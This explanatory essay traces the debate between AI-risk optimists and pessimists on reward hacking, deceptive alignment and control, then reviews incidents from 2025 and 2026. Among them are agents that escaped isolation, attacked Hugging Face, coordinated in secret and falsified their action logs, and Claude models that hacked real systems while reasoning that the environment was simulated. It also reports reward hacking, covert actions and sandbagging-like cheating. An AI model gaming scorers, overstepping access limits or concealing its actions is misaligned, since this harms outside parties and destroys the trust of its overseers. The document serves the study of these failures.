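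The result fits the claim that a trained system can have several goals, each active in some contexts, and that researchers can find and alter one of them. But the network is small, and the team picked it because others had already shown that it behaved this way. The team did not test whether shards bargain or protect themselves. A pessimist could also point out that training with cheese taught the network to seek both the cheese and the top-right corner, when its makers intended only the cheese.

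### Language models and reward hacking

By 2025 people were asking Turner whether language models had proved him wrong. Developers now trained these models with reinforcement learning after teaching them to predict text, and the models often cheated. A model asked to write a program that passes certain tests might write one that contains only the expected answers. Researchers called this "reward hacking", which sounded like the behavior of a system that wants reward.

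Turner replied in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target* that "reward hacking" covers two behaviours. In the first, a model finds an unintended way of appearing to do the task, such as hard-coding test answers. In the second, it pursues the score itself, for example by rewriting its scoring program to return the highest possible number. Only the second would count against his essay. He cited an experiment in which Anthropic led a version of Claude step by step toward opportunities to alter its own reward function. By his count, the model altered it in 8 of about 33,000 trials.

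The distinction is reasonable but difficult to apply. A commenter on the post described a borderline case and doubted that the two categories were natural. The low count in the Anthropic experiment is evidence about tampering, but a model that wants reward could also pursue it without tampering, by choosing whatever it expects to score well. Turner acknowledged that researchers had no reliable test for this. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using the word loosely, copying how AI systems talk in its training text, or treating reward as a means to something else.

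One persistent critic on the forum argued that Turner's essay covers a narrow and largely obsolete class of systems, and that language models do optimize reward, which is why they cheat. He added that even the training methods Turner had in mind can produce a network that internally runs its own reward-seeking procedure. Others asked him for proof that language models optimize reward.

Turner has moved part of the way toward his critics. In 2022 he argued that a system would learn to care about trash or mazes before it had a concept of reward, just as children love their friends before they hear of dopamine. But language models read about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins, so they can already have reward-seeking thoughts for training to strengthen. He now considers a reward-seeking AI more likely than he did then, though he still expects that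 ordinary training will not produce one spontaneously.

This time he said he would be proved wrong if someone published a system that, given a clear choice between getting reward without doing the task and doing the task without reward, chose the reward more than 70% of the time across varied settings. The system would have to act on the reward signal itself, and the behaviour would have to come from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions or demonstrations that teach it to maximize reward. He set a stricter second condition to check whether such a system had merely picked up the idea from stories about AI, for instance by training one on text that never mentions the subject.

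## The optimists' case in 2023 and the replies to it

After Yudkowsky told the Bankless podcast in February 2023 that AI was nearly certain to end humanity, several commentators disagreed with him in public, and some people complained that these critics had not engaged with his actual arguments. Pope attributed this to a pattern Robin Hanson had observed: small groups with unusual beliefs develop their own language, and outsiders rarely learn it, so their objections stay general. Pope, who knew the language and called himself an "alignment insider", went through the interview segment by segment in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, published in March. He estimated the chance of doom at about 5%.

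Pope argued, without proposing a new method, that Yudkowsky had given no good reason to think alignment impossible with the methods in use, which train a network to predict text and then adjust it with a little reinforcement learning. He also expected those methods to last, because researchers had already tried many that sound more alarming, such as networks that edit their own parameters, and most had worked poorly. He wrote that when a new technique does help, it usually works with existing alignment methods after some ordinary engineering. That record covers only systems weaker than people, so a pessimist can accept it and still expect the pattern to break later.

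### Human values and the strawberry

Yudkowsky told his interviewers that it was difficult to get an AI to make a copy of a strawberry that is identical at the cellular level without destroying the world as a side effect. He said he would not call it difficult to align an AI with basic notions of morality.

Pope replied that no upbringing could give a person values centred on duplicating one strawberry, so Yudkowsky was asking for a process unlike the only one known to produce human values. How well developers can instil a behaviour also depends roughly on how much data demonstrates it. Nobody has duplicated a strawberry, but a vast amount of writing shows people acting on human values, following instructions and supervising others. Pope therefore expected alignment with broad human values to be much easier than alignment with the strawberry goal. He did not want a technique that worked equally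 well for every goal, because it would make it easy to build an AI obsessed with paperclips. To duplicate a strawberry, he would train a system with many broad values and then direct it through a long series of supervised research steps.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that failing to instil one odd goal shows that no goal can be instilled. But the task has no human examples partly because humans can't do it, and much of what people would want from a superhuman AI is also beyond human ability. Pope's plan depends on supervisors being able to judge each step of research that they could not have done themselves.

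### What evolution trained

Pope thought the evolution analogy told people "roughly nothing" about how hard alignment would be. He divided any learning system into levels:

| What the level does | In people | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the system has learned | Connections between brain cells | Parameters |
| Applies it to the present situation | Brain activity | Activations (the network's temporary internal numbers) |

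Evolution changes the genome but barely affects what a brain has learned, since each generation has to learn again from its surroundings. Pope compared evolution's task to landing a plane at a particular airport when the pilot can choose only the shape of the fuselage at takeoff. Gradient descent, by contrast, changes an AI's parameters directly. Evolution also could not have selected for people who valued genetic fitness, because ancestral humans had no concept of it. An AI trained on human writing, however, will presumably have a concept of human values while developers are still training it.

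Pope then reconsidered Yudkowsky's example of the human taste for ice cream, a food that did not exist when humans evolved. In the pessimists' version, evolution trained people to want gazelle and honey, and they misbehaved once "deployed" in the modern world. Pope saw two separate training runs. Ancient people received rewards for eating gazelle, modern people receive rewards for eating ice cream, and each group learned to like what it was rewarded for. The lesson for developers, as far as he could tell, was "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". He added that this is not easy, because developers often use learned reward functions and do not know exactly what those functions reward.

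Soares answered this kind of argument later in the year in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*. He imagined someone who trains squirrels to reproduce and concludes from their success that they would never invent birth control. Nobody should expect squirrels to invent it, so the fact that they haven't is no evidence of what cleverer squirrels would do.

Pope's distinction weakens the evolution analogy as a forecast, because two systems trained separately on different data will usually differ more than one system does in two settings. It doesn't remove the worry, since pessimists have examples that do not involve evolution. One is a maze-solving network that sometimes ignored the cheese and went to the top-right corner. It was a single network, trained once by gradient descent and then tested in new mazes.

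### The space of possible minds

Yudkowsky had asked his interviewers to picture all possible minds as a giant sphere, with humanity in one tiny corner. Pope called this extremely misleading, because real data with many dimensions hardly ever fill the space available. A long thread tangled in a room occupies three dimensions, but one number is enough to locate any point on it. Pope pictured the minds that people could build as a hairball of such threads, with vast gaps between them.

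Pope cited two findings that suggest similar training produces similar networks. In one, researchers trained an image classifier by adjusting only 40 numbers, although the network had nearly 30 million parameters. In the other, researchers joined parts of separately trained networks and found that the combination worked. Pope added that human brains and leading AI systems already learn in similar ways, mostly by prediction with some reinforcement, and that developers train the systems largely on human text. He concluded that near-future AIs would resemble people more than Yudkowsky's sphere implies.

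The findings concern how networks represent images and other data, while the dispute is about what an AI system wants. Soares illustrated the difference by imagining an AI trained to reproduce John von Neumann's thoughts. It might think exactly as he would, notice that it is not human, and reason in his style that it should examine its own motives before helping the "strange aliens" who built it. Pope's argument gives a reason to expect human-like thinking, but it does not establish whether human-like motives would come with it.

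Pope did address motives in discussing Yudkowsky's "very unreliable wild guess" that a system trained to predict humans might come to like tiny human-like things that are easy to predict. He replied that predicting text is something these models do, not something they want. He compared this to water, which runs downhill but doesn't dig a deeper lakebed. When models were told in a prompt that they could influence their future training texts, they did not simply pick the most predictable ones. He also wrote that people, whose brains are trained to predict what they see, never want to sit in a dark room where prediction is easy. After readers objected, he conceded that he had overclaimed, since some people may come to dislike unpredictable surroundings, but he still thought such desires were rare.

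### Whether alignment resembles computer security

Yudkowsky often recommended the "security mindset" of computer security experts, who assume that a design has flaws until they have failed to break it. Pope thought machine learning was too strange for intuitions borrowed from other fields. A rocket would explode if someone doubled its fuel tank at random, but engineers can double the size of a network, swap its neighbouring layers with little harm, or add a skill to it by arithmetic on its parameters, and it usually still works.

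Pope thought the larger difference was that a security engineer faces an opponent. A defence that blocks 99% of new attacks soon blocks almost none, because attackers adapt. But if a training method gives an AI good values 99% of the time, no enemy is searching for the 1% of cases where it fails, and gradient descent will not change to make it fail. Pope suggested raising the figure by training several systems and having them check one another. If each of three runs failed independently 1% of the time, all three would fail once in a million attempts. But if they failed for a shared reason, such as a flaw in the training data, the extra runs would add almost no protection.

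Users attack AI systems, most visibly by writing prompts that get around a chatbot's rules. Pope pointed out that the user is the adversary in such cases, and that ChatGPT does not steer ordinary conversations toward breaking its own rules. He also doubted that an AI must withstand every attack to have good values. Enough pain or exhaustion could make any person act badly, but a decent person tries to avoid being put in that position.

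Pope accepted that a badly misaligned AI would be an intelligent adversary. He proposed to avoid creating one, so that the core of the problem would not involve an adversary, and noted that Yudkowsky wanted the same but thought it much harder. The analogy therefore depends on the question it was supposed to help answer, which is whether training tends to produce good values or hidden bad ones. Developers mostly face ordinary engineering if the values are good, but otherwise they face an adversary without at first knowing it.

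Pope also questioned Yudkowsky's record of judging how hard things are. In an argument with Christiano, Yudkowsky had assumed that generative adversarial networks, a method for producing images, could not have worked on the first try. Their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, said that they did, and that it took him less than a day. Pope added that veteran theorists had once explained, wrongly, why large neural networks would memorize their training data and fail on anything new.

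Pope's sharpest objection was to Yudkowsky's remark in the interview that he must be wrong about something, but that a first-time rocket builder who is wrong should not expect the rocket to fly twice as high on half the fuel. Pope thought this compared Yudkowsky to the wrong person. An engineer's mistake makes the rocket less likely to fly, but Yudkowsky is like a bystander who says that it cannot fly, and a mistake in the bystander's reasons should make success more likely. Pope's argument is correct for anyone whose pessimism rests on particular arguments. But Yudkowsky's remark was ambiguous, as Pope acknowledged, and may have been about the optimists' mistakes.

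### "This is kinda long"

In his first comment on Pope's post, Yudkowsky asked which part Pope thought was strongest, so that he could examine it as a sample if he had time. He also wondered why Pope had answered an off-the-cuff podcast for beginners when more detailed arguments were available.

Pope said he would most like a response on evolution, but he pointed to the passage on self-improvement, where he was "pretty sure" that Yudkowsky was simply wrong. Yudkowsky had said in the interview that current AI does not get smarter as people run it, and Pope had answered that models do get smarter as developers train them. Yudkowsky replied that Pope had "straightforwardly completely misunderstood", since he meant that GPT-4 learns nothing lasting from each use after training. Pope admitted that this reading had never occurred to him. He added the correction to his post but argued that the corrected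 claim was wrong too. He wrote that developers choose to separate acting from learning, and that OpenAI could update GPT-4 in the middle of a conversation if it accepted the cost and the risk that users would feed it bad data. He also said that some researchers already built systems that learn continuously, without any huge gain in how much they learned from each example.

Yudkowsky then advised Pope to pick one item from "AGI Ruin". Pope answered that he had done so seven months earlier, in a post on the item about evolution, and that that post had received less than 5% of the comments the new one received in a day.

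Readers disagreed about whether Yudkowsky had done enough to answer Pope. One wrote that people in alignment often complain that critics ignore their ideas, yet Pope had engaged with those ideas and been dismissed. Another, who had donated to MIRI, thought it ironic that Yudkowsky of all people should object to length. His defenders pointed out that he had already argued at length with Christiano, Ngo and Shah, and that asking for one point was better than not replying. Another commenter thought Pope was really writing for the podcast's listeners, who could benefit whether or not Yudkowsky replied.

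Asking for a sample is a sensible way to decide whether to read a long critique, but this sample was a poor one. Pope chose the passage where he was most confident he had found an error. His misreading of one remark about running GPT-4 is not evidence about his treatment of evolution, which mattered far more to the case for doom.

### Culture and the sharp left turn

On 11 April 2023 Pope published *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, a response to Soares's forecast that an AI's abilities would suddenly generalize while its alignment did not. Supporters of the forecast often pointed to human history, in which evolution slowly built the brain and human abilities then advanced faster than evolution. Pope argued that this happened because of a kind of waste unique to evolution.

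When most animals die, nearly everything they learned is lost, and only a slight change in the mix of genes carries over. If a brain makes two small updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. Once people could teach their children, some of that learning survived. Pope calculated that even if only one part in 10,000 did, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times faster than genes. Individual brains had been improving smoothly, and the sudden jump came when culture began to preserve some of what they learned.

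Pope argued that AI developers have no such reserve to release, because they put most of their computing power into one large training run instead of spending it on millions of short runs and deleting the results. Each leading model also uses several times more computing power than the last, so even perfect reuse of all the earlier work would produce a modest gain. He compared evolution to a car company run by "insane space clowns" who use landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers can learn nothing about their own cars from the explosions.

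He still thought AI might take off quickly, for instance when AIs do most AI research or gather their own training data. He expected these takeoffs to be less abrupt than the human one and easier to study in advance. He also listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent capability advances, and expected no catastrophic conflict in any of the 88 pairings.

After the essay won a prize, Zvi Mowshowitz replied with *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*. He objected to Pope's rule that people should stop citing evolution altogether once they understand why one historical jump occurred, if the cause does not apply to AI. He thought this rule would require them to discard most historical comparisons. Other readers found Pope's two routes to a fast takeoff suspiciously similar to culture, since AIs that improve the training of other AIs are doing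 roughly what human teachers do. One asked why farming and cities brought another jump much later if culture explains the first.

A more detailed objection disputed Pope's account of the history. Animals pass on what they learn in many ways, including imitation, and about a tenth of the cells in some parts of the monkey brain respond both when the animal acts and when it watches another do the same. If animals could learn from each other long before humans existed, it is odd that none had already made so large a gain from it. Perhaps humans found something more specific, such as symbolic language, and nobody knows whether there is an equivalent for AI to find. Another reader offered evidence that fits Pope's account better. Neanderthal stone tools hardly changed in half a million years, whereas the technology of *Homo sapiens* has advanced faster and faster.

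The critic who disputed the history also offered an easy experiment: if a user explains something new to GPT-4 and then opens a new conversation, the model does not retain it. Pope blamed a very similar flaw for evolution's wasted learning, so the claim of "no such gap" is too strong. The experiment does not show that repairing the flaw would produce a billionfold gain, and the systems that learn continuously suggest that it would not. Pope's essay still removes one argument for a sharp left turn, which leaves the forecast dependent on claims about AI itself.

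### Knowing what people value

In October 2023 Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch, an organization that studies trends in AI, argued on LessWrong that language models had weakened an older fear that it would be too hard to write down everything a person wants. Yudkowsky had illustrated the difficulty in 2007 with a story about a wish-granting machine. A man asks it to get his mother out of a burning building, and it blows up the building, which throws her out. Barnett observed that GPT-4 could recognize from a description that this was a bad rescue. He concluded that developers had something close to a usable, inspectable measure of human judgement, and he took MIRI's earlier writing to have treated getting one as a major part of the alignment problem.

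Yudkowsky and his colleagues answered that they had always expected a capable AI to understand what people want. A decade earlier, Bensinger had published an essay called "The genie knows, but doesn't care". Barnett said he had not accused them of predicting that AI would misunderstand what people want. He had claimed that people had gained a way to specify their values, whether or not a given AI adopted them.

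Both sides were partly right. A good judge of outcomes is useful, and it was not obvious in 2007 that developers would get one so early. But GPT-4's approval is an imperfect score, so Jenner and Treutlein's warning about systems that search hard for high scores applies to it too.

### "AI is easy to control"

In late November 2023 Pope and Nora Belrose, who led interpretability research at the open research group EleutherAI, made the optimists' case in an essay. They estimated the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, which they called "a tail risk worth considering". Belrose later said that the figure left out disasters caused by people misusing AI.

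Belrose and Pope compared controlling an AI with bringing up a child. Parents cannot see or adjust the connections in a child's brain and have to rely on example, reward and punishment, yet most children grow up reasonably kind. Developers can read every parameter of a network and calculate which changes would produce the behaviour they want, which Belrose and Pope called "white box" access. They argued that training would remove a secret plan to kill people, because gradient descent would take apart the circuitry that held the plan and reuse that circuitry to improve performance.

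Developers also control everything the AI sees. They can test it in many simulated situations, reset its memory each time, and repeat an experiment exactly, which no psychologist can do with a person.

Third, Belrose and Pope expected an AI to learn basic human values early, because those values are fairly simple and appear throughout human writing. Pope later argued that as systems became able to learn more, developers would build an aligned one before they built one able to destroy civilization. Each generation of controllable AIs could then help control the next.

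### Access, understanding and care

Soares, who admitted that he had only skimmed the essay, agreed that having the parameters was a reason for hope but thought progress in understanding them was too slow. He expected that by studying a network's insides, researchers would learn how to make it more capable before they learned how to align it. He also distrusted first theories. Newton's mechanics held up for two centuries but failed at very high speeds, and he thought the first theory of how an AI thinks would get its real test only when the AI could overpower people.

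On values, he thought the essay confused an AI's ability to work out what people want, which nobody had ever disputed, with the AI caring about what they want.

Pope replied that Soares had badly misread the essay. He said "white box" had almost nothing to do with understanding a network, because gradient descent can adjust every parameter effectively even if the developer has no idea how the network works. He also said the essay's argument about values was that training can easily connect them to an AI's decisions, so they are likely to take hold early, not that an AI would know them. A commenter answered that the essay's own examples were about judging moral questions, not about caring.

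Pope's correction improves the argument and shows where it needs support. Powerful optimization does not solve the problem, raised in "AGI Ruin", that other values can earn the same training score as the intended ones.

Sam Marks, an alignment researcher, raised a similar worry in a long comment on the essay. He agreed with much of it, including the advantages of full access and the weakness of the evolution analogy. But he thought that easily learned values would not help if, as Yudkowsky had also warned, training rewarded what looks good to human evaluators over what they want. A model that knows people press a thumbs-up button might come to value either the button press or the person's happiness, and both may be equally simple for it to represent. He thought the problem might emerge suddenly, since a system can exploit its overseers only once it is clever enough.

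Marks was also optimistic about systems of roughly human ability. He worried about AIs much smarter than any person, acting where people cannot easily monitor them. He disagreed most with the claim that each generation can control the next, and wanted an argument for it beyond the intuition that gradual improvement should work. He was right to ask for one, because small risks add up over many handovers. If each handover succeeds 99% of the time, ten in a row succeed about 90% of the time. Keeping the total risk near 1% would require each to succeed about 99.9% of the time. Handovers might get easier as the helpers improve, but Belrose and Pope would need to show that.

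### Whether the argument covers other kinds of AI

Byrnes (2023) replied on 1 December 2023 in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. He first argued that even if control has an easy technical solution, some people would still build an AI that badly wants something to happen, because they want it themselves, because they think it unethical to make a servant with no aspirations, or just to see what happens. He leaned toward thinking that such AIs would eventually overpower humanity, and could not see how anyone who considered this carefully would put the risk at 1%. Belrose replied that good people have kept dangerous people more or less under control for millennia, and that good AIs should be able to control rogue ones. Another commenter countered with the slave trade and the killing of Native Americans.

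Byrnes also thought that almost all the evidence came from language models. He expected the most powerful AI to work more like a brain, learning continuously from its own experience and planning to get what it wants. Several of the essay's claims do not fit such a system. A person can keep a secret desire for years without the brain erasing it. Someone lying in bed can make a discovery with no new input, so controlling a mind's inputs is not enough to control its thoughts. And an experiment on a system that never stops learning goes out of date as soon as the system learns something new. He asked Belrose and Pope to say plainly that the essay would not apply if future AI were trained differently, because some people building such systems were citing it as reassurance. He found many of the essay's claims, and many of the pessimists' claims, plausible if developers kept to the methods of 2023.

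Belrose denied that the arguments depended on language models. She thought they held wherever developers could optimize the network directly. Researchers could include continuous learning in their experiments, she argued, by letting the system learn in different settings and observing how it changed. She added that unstable learning would damage an AI's abilities as well as its alignment.

Her answer works best for the argument about access, since developers could adjust the parameters of a brain-like AI just as they adjust a chatbot's. It works less well for the argument about order, which depends on the training data. Language models are exposed to human values early because their training starts with a huge amount of human writing. A system that learned mostly by trial and error, on tasks where only results counted, might become very capable before it had any reason to learn those values.

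### Counting the ways to go wrong

Some pessimists thought deceptive alignment was likely because only a few goals would make an AI honestly well behaved, whereas an enormous number would give it a reason to fake good behaviour until it was safe to stop. If training picks out one of the goals that lead to good behaviour, they argued, it will probably produce an AI that is faking. In February 2024, Belrose and Pope replied in "Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom" that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot learn anything general, which is plainly false.

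A small example shows what they meant. A network has to answer yes or no for each of the 16 possible strings of four bits, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules. It is trained on the right answers for 12 of the strings. That leaves 2⁴ = 16 rules that fit the training data, and only one of them gives the right answers for the other four strings. If training picked one of the 16 at random, it would find the true rule about 6% of the time. With 30 unseen strings, the chance would be less than one in a billion. Real networks often do learn the true rule, so training does not choose evenly among the rules that fit, and the number of bad rules is not enough to predict whether a network will learn one.

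Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who had made a similar argument, replied that they should instead count the ways a network could carry out each rule, and that simple rules can be carried out in many more ways than complicated ones. Suppose each rule is written as a 20-bit program, and the true rule, "copy the first bit", needs only five of those bits. The other 15 can be anything, so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 programs follow the true rule. If each of the 15 false rules needs 12 bits, because it has to list exceptions, only 2⁸ = 256 programs follow each one, or 3,840 altogether. A program chosen at random from all those that fit the training data would follow the true rule about 90% of the time.

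A count that accounts for simplicity can agree with what networks do, so the success of machine learning refutes only the version that ignores simplicity, which was the one that made scheming look almost inevitable. The remaining question is whether schemers are simple. Hubinger had suggested that a network might more easily store a short goal and work out that it should behave well than store a full account of what people want. Pope had already answered this in September 2023. He thought training favours short chains of computation, because a short chain fits at more depths in a network than a long one does. An AI that has to reason its way to good behaviour every time would need a longer chain than one that simply behaves well. Both accounts are plausible, and neither man had measured anything in a real network that would decide between them.

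### Work since 2025

Belrose has since tried to measure part of it. In early 2025 she and Adam Scherlis published a method for estimating the probability that randomly drawn parameters produce a given behaviour. They found that networks that fit their training data but generalize badly occupy a smaller share of possible parameter settings than networks that generalize well. This supports her view that neural networks generalize well by default, and also fits Hubinger's way of counting. The experiments did not compare honest systems with scheming ones, so the share schemers would occupy is still unknown.

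In March 2025 Turner, by then at Google DeepMind, warned that training text full of predictions about treacherous AI might teach models to behave as predicted. He suggested filtering out such text or adding more accounts of AI behaving well. He still thinks, as he and Pope did in 2022, that training data largely determines what a system comes to value, but this view now gives him a reason to worry about models trained on decades of stories about AI turning against its creators.

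## The main disagreements and what AI systems have shown since

In 2023 both sides were arguing mostly about systems that nobody had built. Developers have since released far more capable ones and let them work on computers for hours or days at a time, and several groups have studied how they misbehave. The results bear on four *cruxes*, points on which changing one's mind would also change one's estimate of the danger. Few people in 2023 wrote down predictions that could be scored, so the table lists what their arguments implied.

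| Crux | Pessimists' expectation | Optimists' expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Does training instil the goals developers intend? | No. A system picks up whatever happened to score well. | Mostly. A system learns what its data and rewards teach it. |
| Does deception arise without training for it? | Yes, once a system understands its situation. | Rarely. Training dismantles hidden plans. |
| Does alignment lag when abilities jump? | Yes, suddenly and fatally. | No. Existing methods keep working after some engineering. |
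| Does evidence from present systems apply to much smarter ones? | Very little of it does. | Much of it does. |

### Bad habits that spread

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*, a study of the effects of training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. On questions the researchers had selected about other subjects, the model then gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. Some of the malicious answers recommended that AI enslave humanity. The broad misbehaviour did not appear in a control version, where the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

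A pessimist sees a small change to one behaviour unintentionally altering many others. An optimist can point to the control. Because the code was the same in both versions, the model seems to have learned something about the character of the person who would write it. Models get their ideas of good and bad character from human text, and training can presumably draw on the good ones too. Both readings fit the data, but the experiment is evidence against the idea that developers can predict the effects of training by reading the training examples one at a time.

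Anthropic tested a more realistic case in November 2025. It gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in real coding environments where cheating was possible. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also did worse things that the training had not rewarded. When asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Standard safety training later improved its behaviour in conversation but much less in longer tasks.

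The researchers also found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, although the model cheated just as much. These results fit poorly with a simple version of either view. Training on an imperfect score did produce traits that the developers never intended, as "AGI Ruin" had warned, but a short change to the instructions removed most of them. The documents about cheating also make the experiment weaker evidence about what ordinary training produces.

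None of this establishes that the model wanted its reward. Alex Turner, posting as TurnTrout, criticized a comparison between reward hacking and a 1902 bounty in Hanoi, where the government paid for rat tails and people began farming rats. He pointed out that those people already wanted money, whereas a model does not begin training with a desire for reward. That difference matters for predicting what a smarter system would do, though it might not matter to a victim of the cheating.

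### Concealment without instruction

In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, worked with OpenAI to measure and reduce what they called covert actions, such as withholding or distorting relevant information. In 26 evaluations that differed from the situations in training, OpenAI's o3 model acted covertly in about 13% of cases. After the researchers trained it to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before it acted, the rate fell to 0.4%. For a smaller model, o4-mini, it fell from 8.7% to 0.3%.

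The thirtyfold reduction in covert actions seems to support the optimists, but the trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that the situation looked like a test. The researchers altered that reasoning and found that awareness of a test lowered the rate of covert actions, so some of the improvement may disappear outside tests. Yudkowsky had warned in 2022 that behaviour stops being informative once a system understands its situation. These models understood their situation imperfectly, and the researchers could still read their reasoning.

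The most serious case was an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity evaluations on several models with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI described the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of the tasks.

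The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two people from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, each meant to work alone, had discovered a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them later took part in the attack.

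According to METR, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their automated scorer worked. Many of them had received tasks that were impossible because of a flaw in the evaluation. They looked for another way to pass and within hours found how to produce the correct answers. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got the answers, so they worked together on ways to fool it. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the others.

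The agents also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined, an agent disguised one command as another. All the cases METR saw were small. The investigators relied heavily on AI tools, which METR called often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, so the exact figures are less reliable than the general picture.

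These findings partly support the pessimists, because nobody trained the agents to forge records and they did so as a means to something else. But METR did not find deceptive alignment in the pessimists' sense, since the agents were trying to get a score on a test. Several writers on the forum accept this distinction but still argue that a system that will attack another company for a score can't be trusted to help build its successors.

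Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, had expected to find that a few agents had escaped separately and stolen the answers. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) listed five things she had got wrong, including the scale, the cooperation and the attempts to alter records. She thought the agents "were really not trying very hard to be sneaky", because they were trying to fool a scorer, not human investigators. To her, the incident felt more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover by way of the AI company itself. This estimate shows how alarmed she was, but it is hard to use as a measurement because nobody knows how much harder the remaining steps are.

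In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar treats the event as more a systems problem than an alignment problem, and objects to accounts that describe the agents as giddy or self-sacrificing. Such language can mislead, and better isolation would probably have prevented the attack. But isolation and alignment are separate protections, and the attack shows how the models behaved when isolation failed.

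### Reasoning that favours the task

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its own Claude models had broken into real systems during security exercises. Each model had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In July, the company had attributed three of the incidents mostly to this error, because the models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that the internet was simulated. By September, it thought it had accepted that reasoning too quickly.

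In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials that one of those systems leaked to enter a security company's database. In its reasoning, it repeatedly described all this as happening inside a simulation.

To test whether that belief was driving its actions, Anthropic re-ran the model from points in the middle of the incident with edited evidence. Clearer signs that the environment was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw individual results without the history were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased toward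 whatever allowed it to continue.

Two other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model decided after a long investigation that it was working on a replica of the whole internet. It then realized its mistake and stopped, but in most re-runs it carried on.

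Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. On the question of deception, these findings are better evidence for the optimists than the OpenAI case. They also reveal a problem that neither side had emphasized, which is that a model may mislead its overseers without planning to if it reasons its way to a convenient belief. A monitor that Anthropic tested, which reads models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning was persuasive.

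### Whether alignment keeps up

The best evidence that alignment can keep pace comes from experiments that automate alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to each of ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy (flattering the user's opinions), invented facts and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents worked on each fault for up to two days. Each agent would read the literature, write a training method, apply it for about half an hour to a small open model of two to seven billion parameters, and receive a score.

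The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If a model starts at 0.6 on a benchmark and reaches 0.9, the method has closed 0.3 of the available 0.4, or 75%. For each fault, Chen and colleagues combined the results from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and then takes a root. A method that closes 75% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third therefore scores zero, while an ordinary average would give it 50%. This makes it harder for a method to score well by exploiting the quirks of a single test.

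For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's results on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They reduced the faults but did not eliminate them. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, according to a summary by Anthropic, but in two comparison runs on sycophancy, the full system closed only 23% and 29%.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The best agent method beat the best human proposal on all seven faults for which people proposed methods, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not consider this a fair test, because the agents could revise their methods after seeing results and the people could not. The agents' figure is also partly luck, because it is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

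The optimists, along with Christiano and Ngo, had hoped that AI would become useful for alignment research before it became dangerous. These agents were useful and made no obvious attempt at sabotage, but they cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a better score through random variation. The task was one of the easiest in the field to supervise, because a benchmark already existed for each fault, whereas Yudkowsky worried about problems that people have not discovered and proposals that they cannot check. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise, and they did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

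A second experiment came closer to the optimists' hope that each generation of AI can help control the next. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a model only two points higher on a capability index. In about 60 hours and with about 2,400 examples, it brought the early version, which had already received some alignment training, to 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The result supports one small step between generations, but the optimists' hope depends on many such steps succeeding.

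The evidence from accidents is less encouraging. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that in Mythos 5. It had never tested its models on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. When it later built a simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

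An optimist would call this the normal process of finding a fault and reducing it. A pessimist would point out that the company learned of the fault from a real break-in, and that 30% is a high rate for a known problem. The newer models acted harmfully only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true of the copy. The 30% rate could therefore overstate or understate how often they would act harmfully in a real system.

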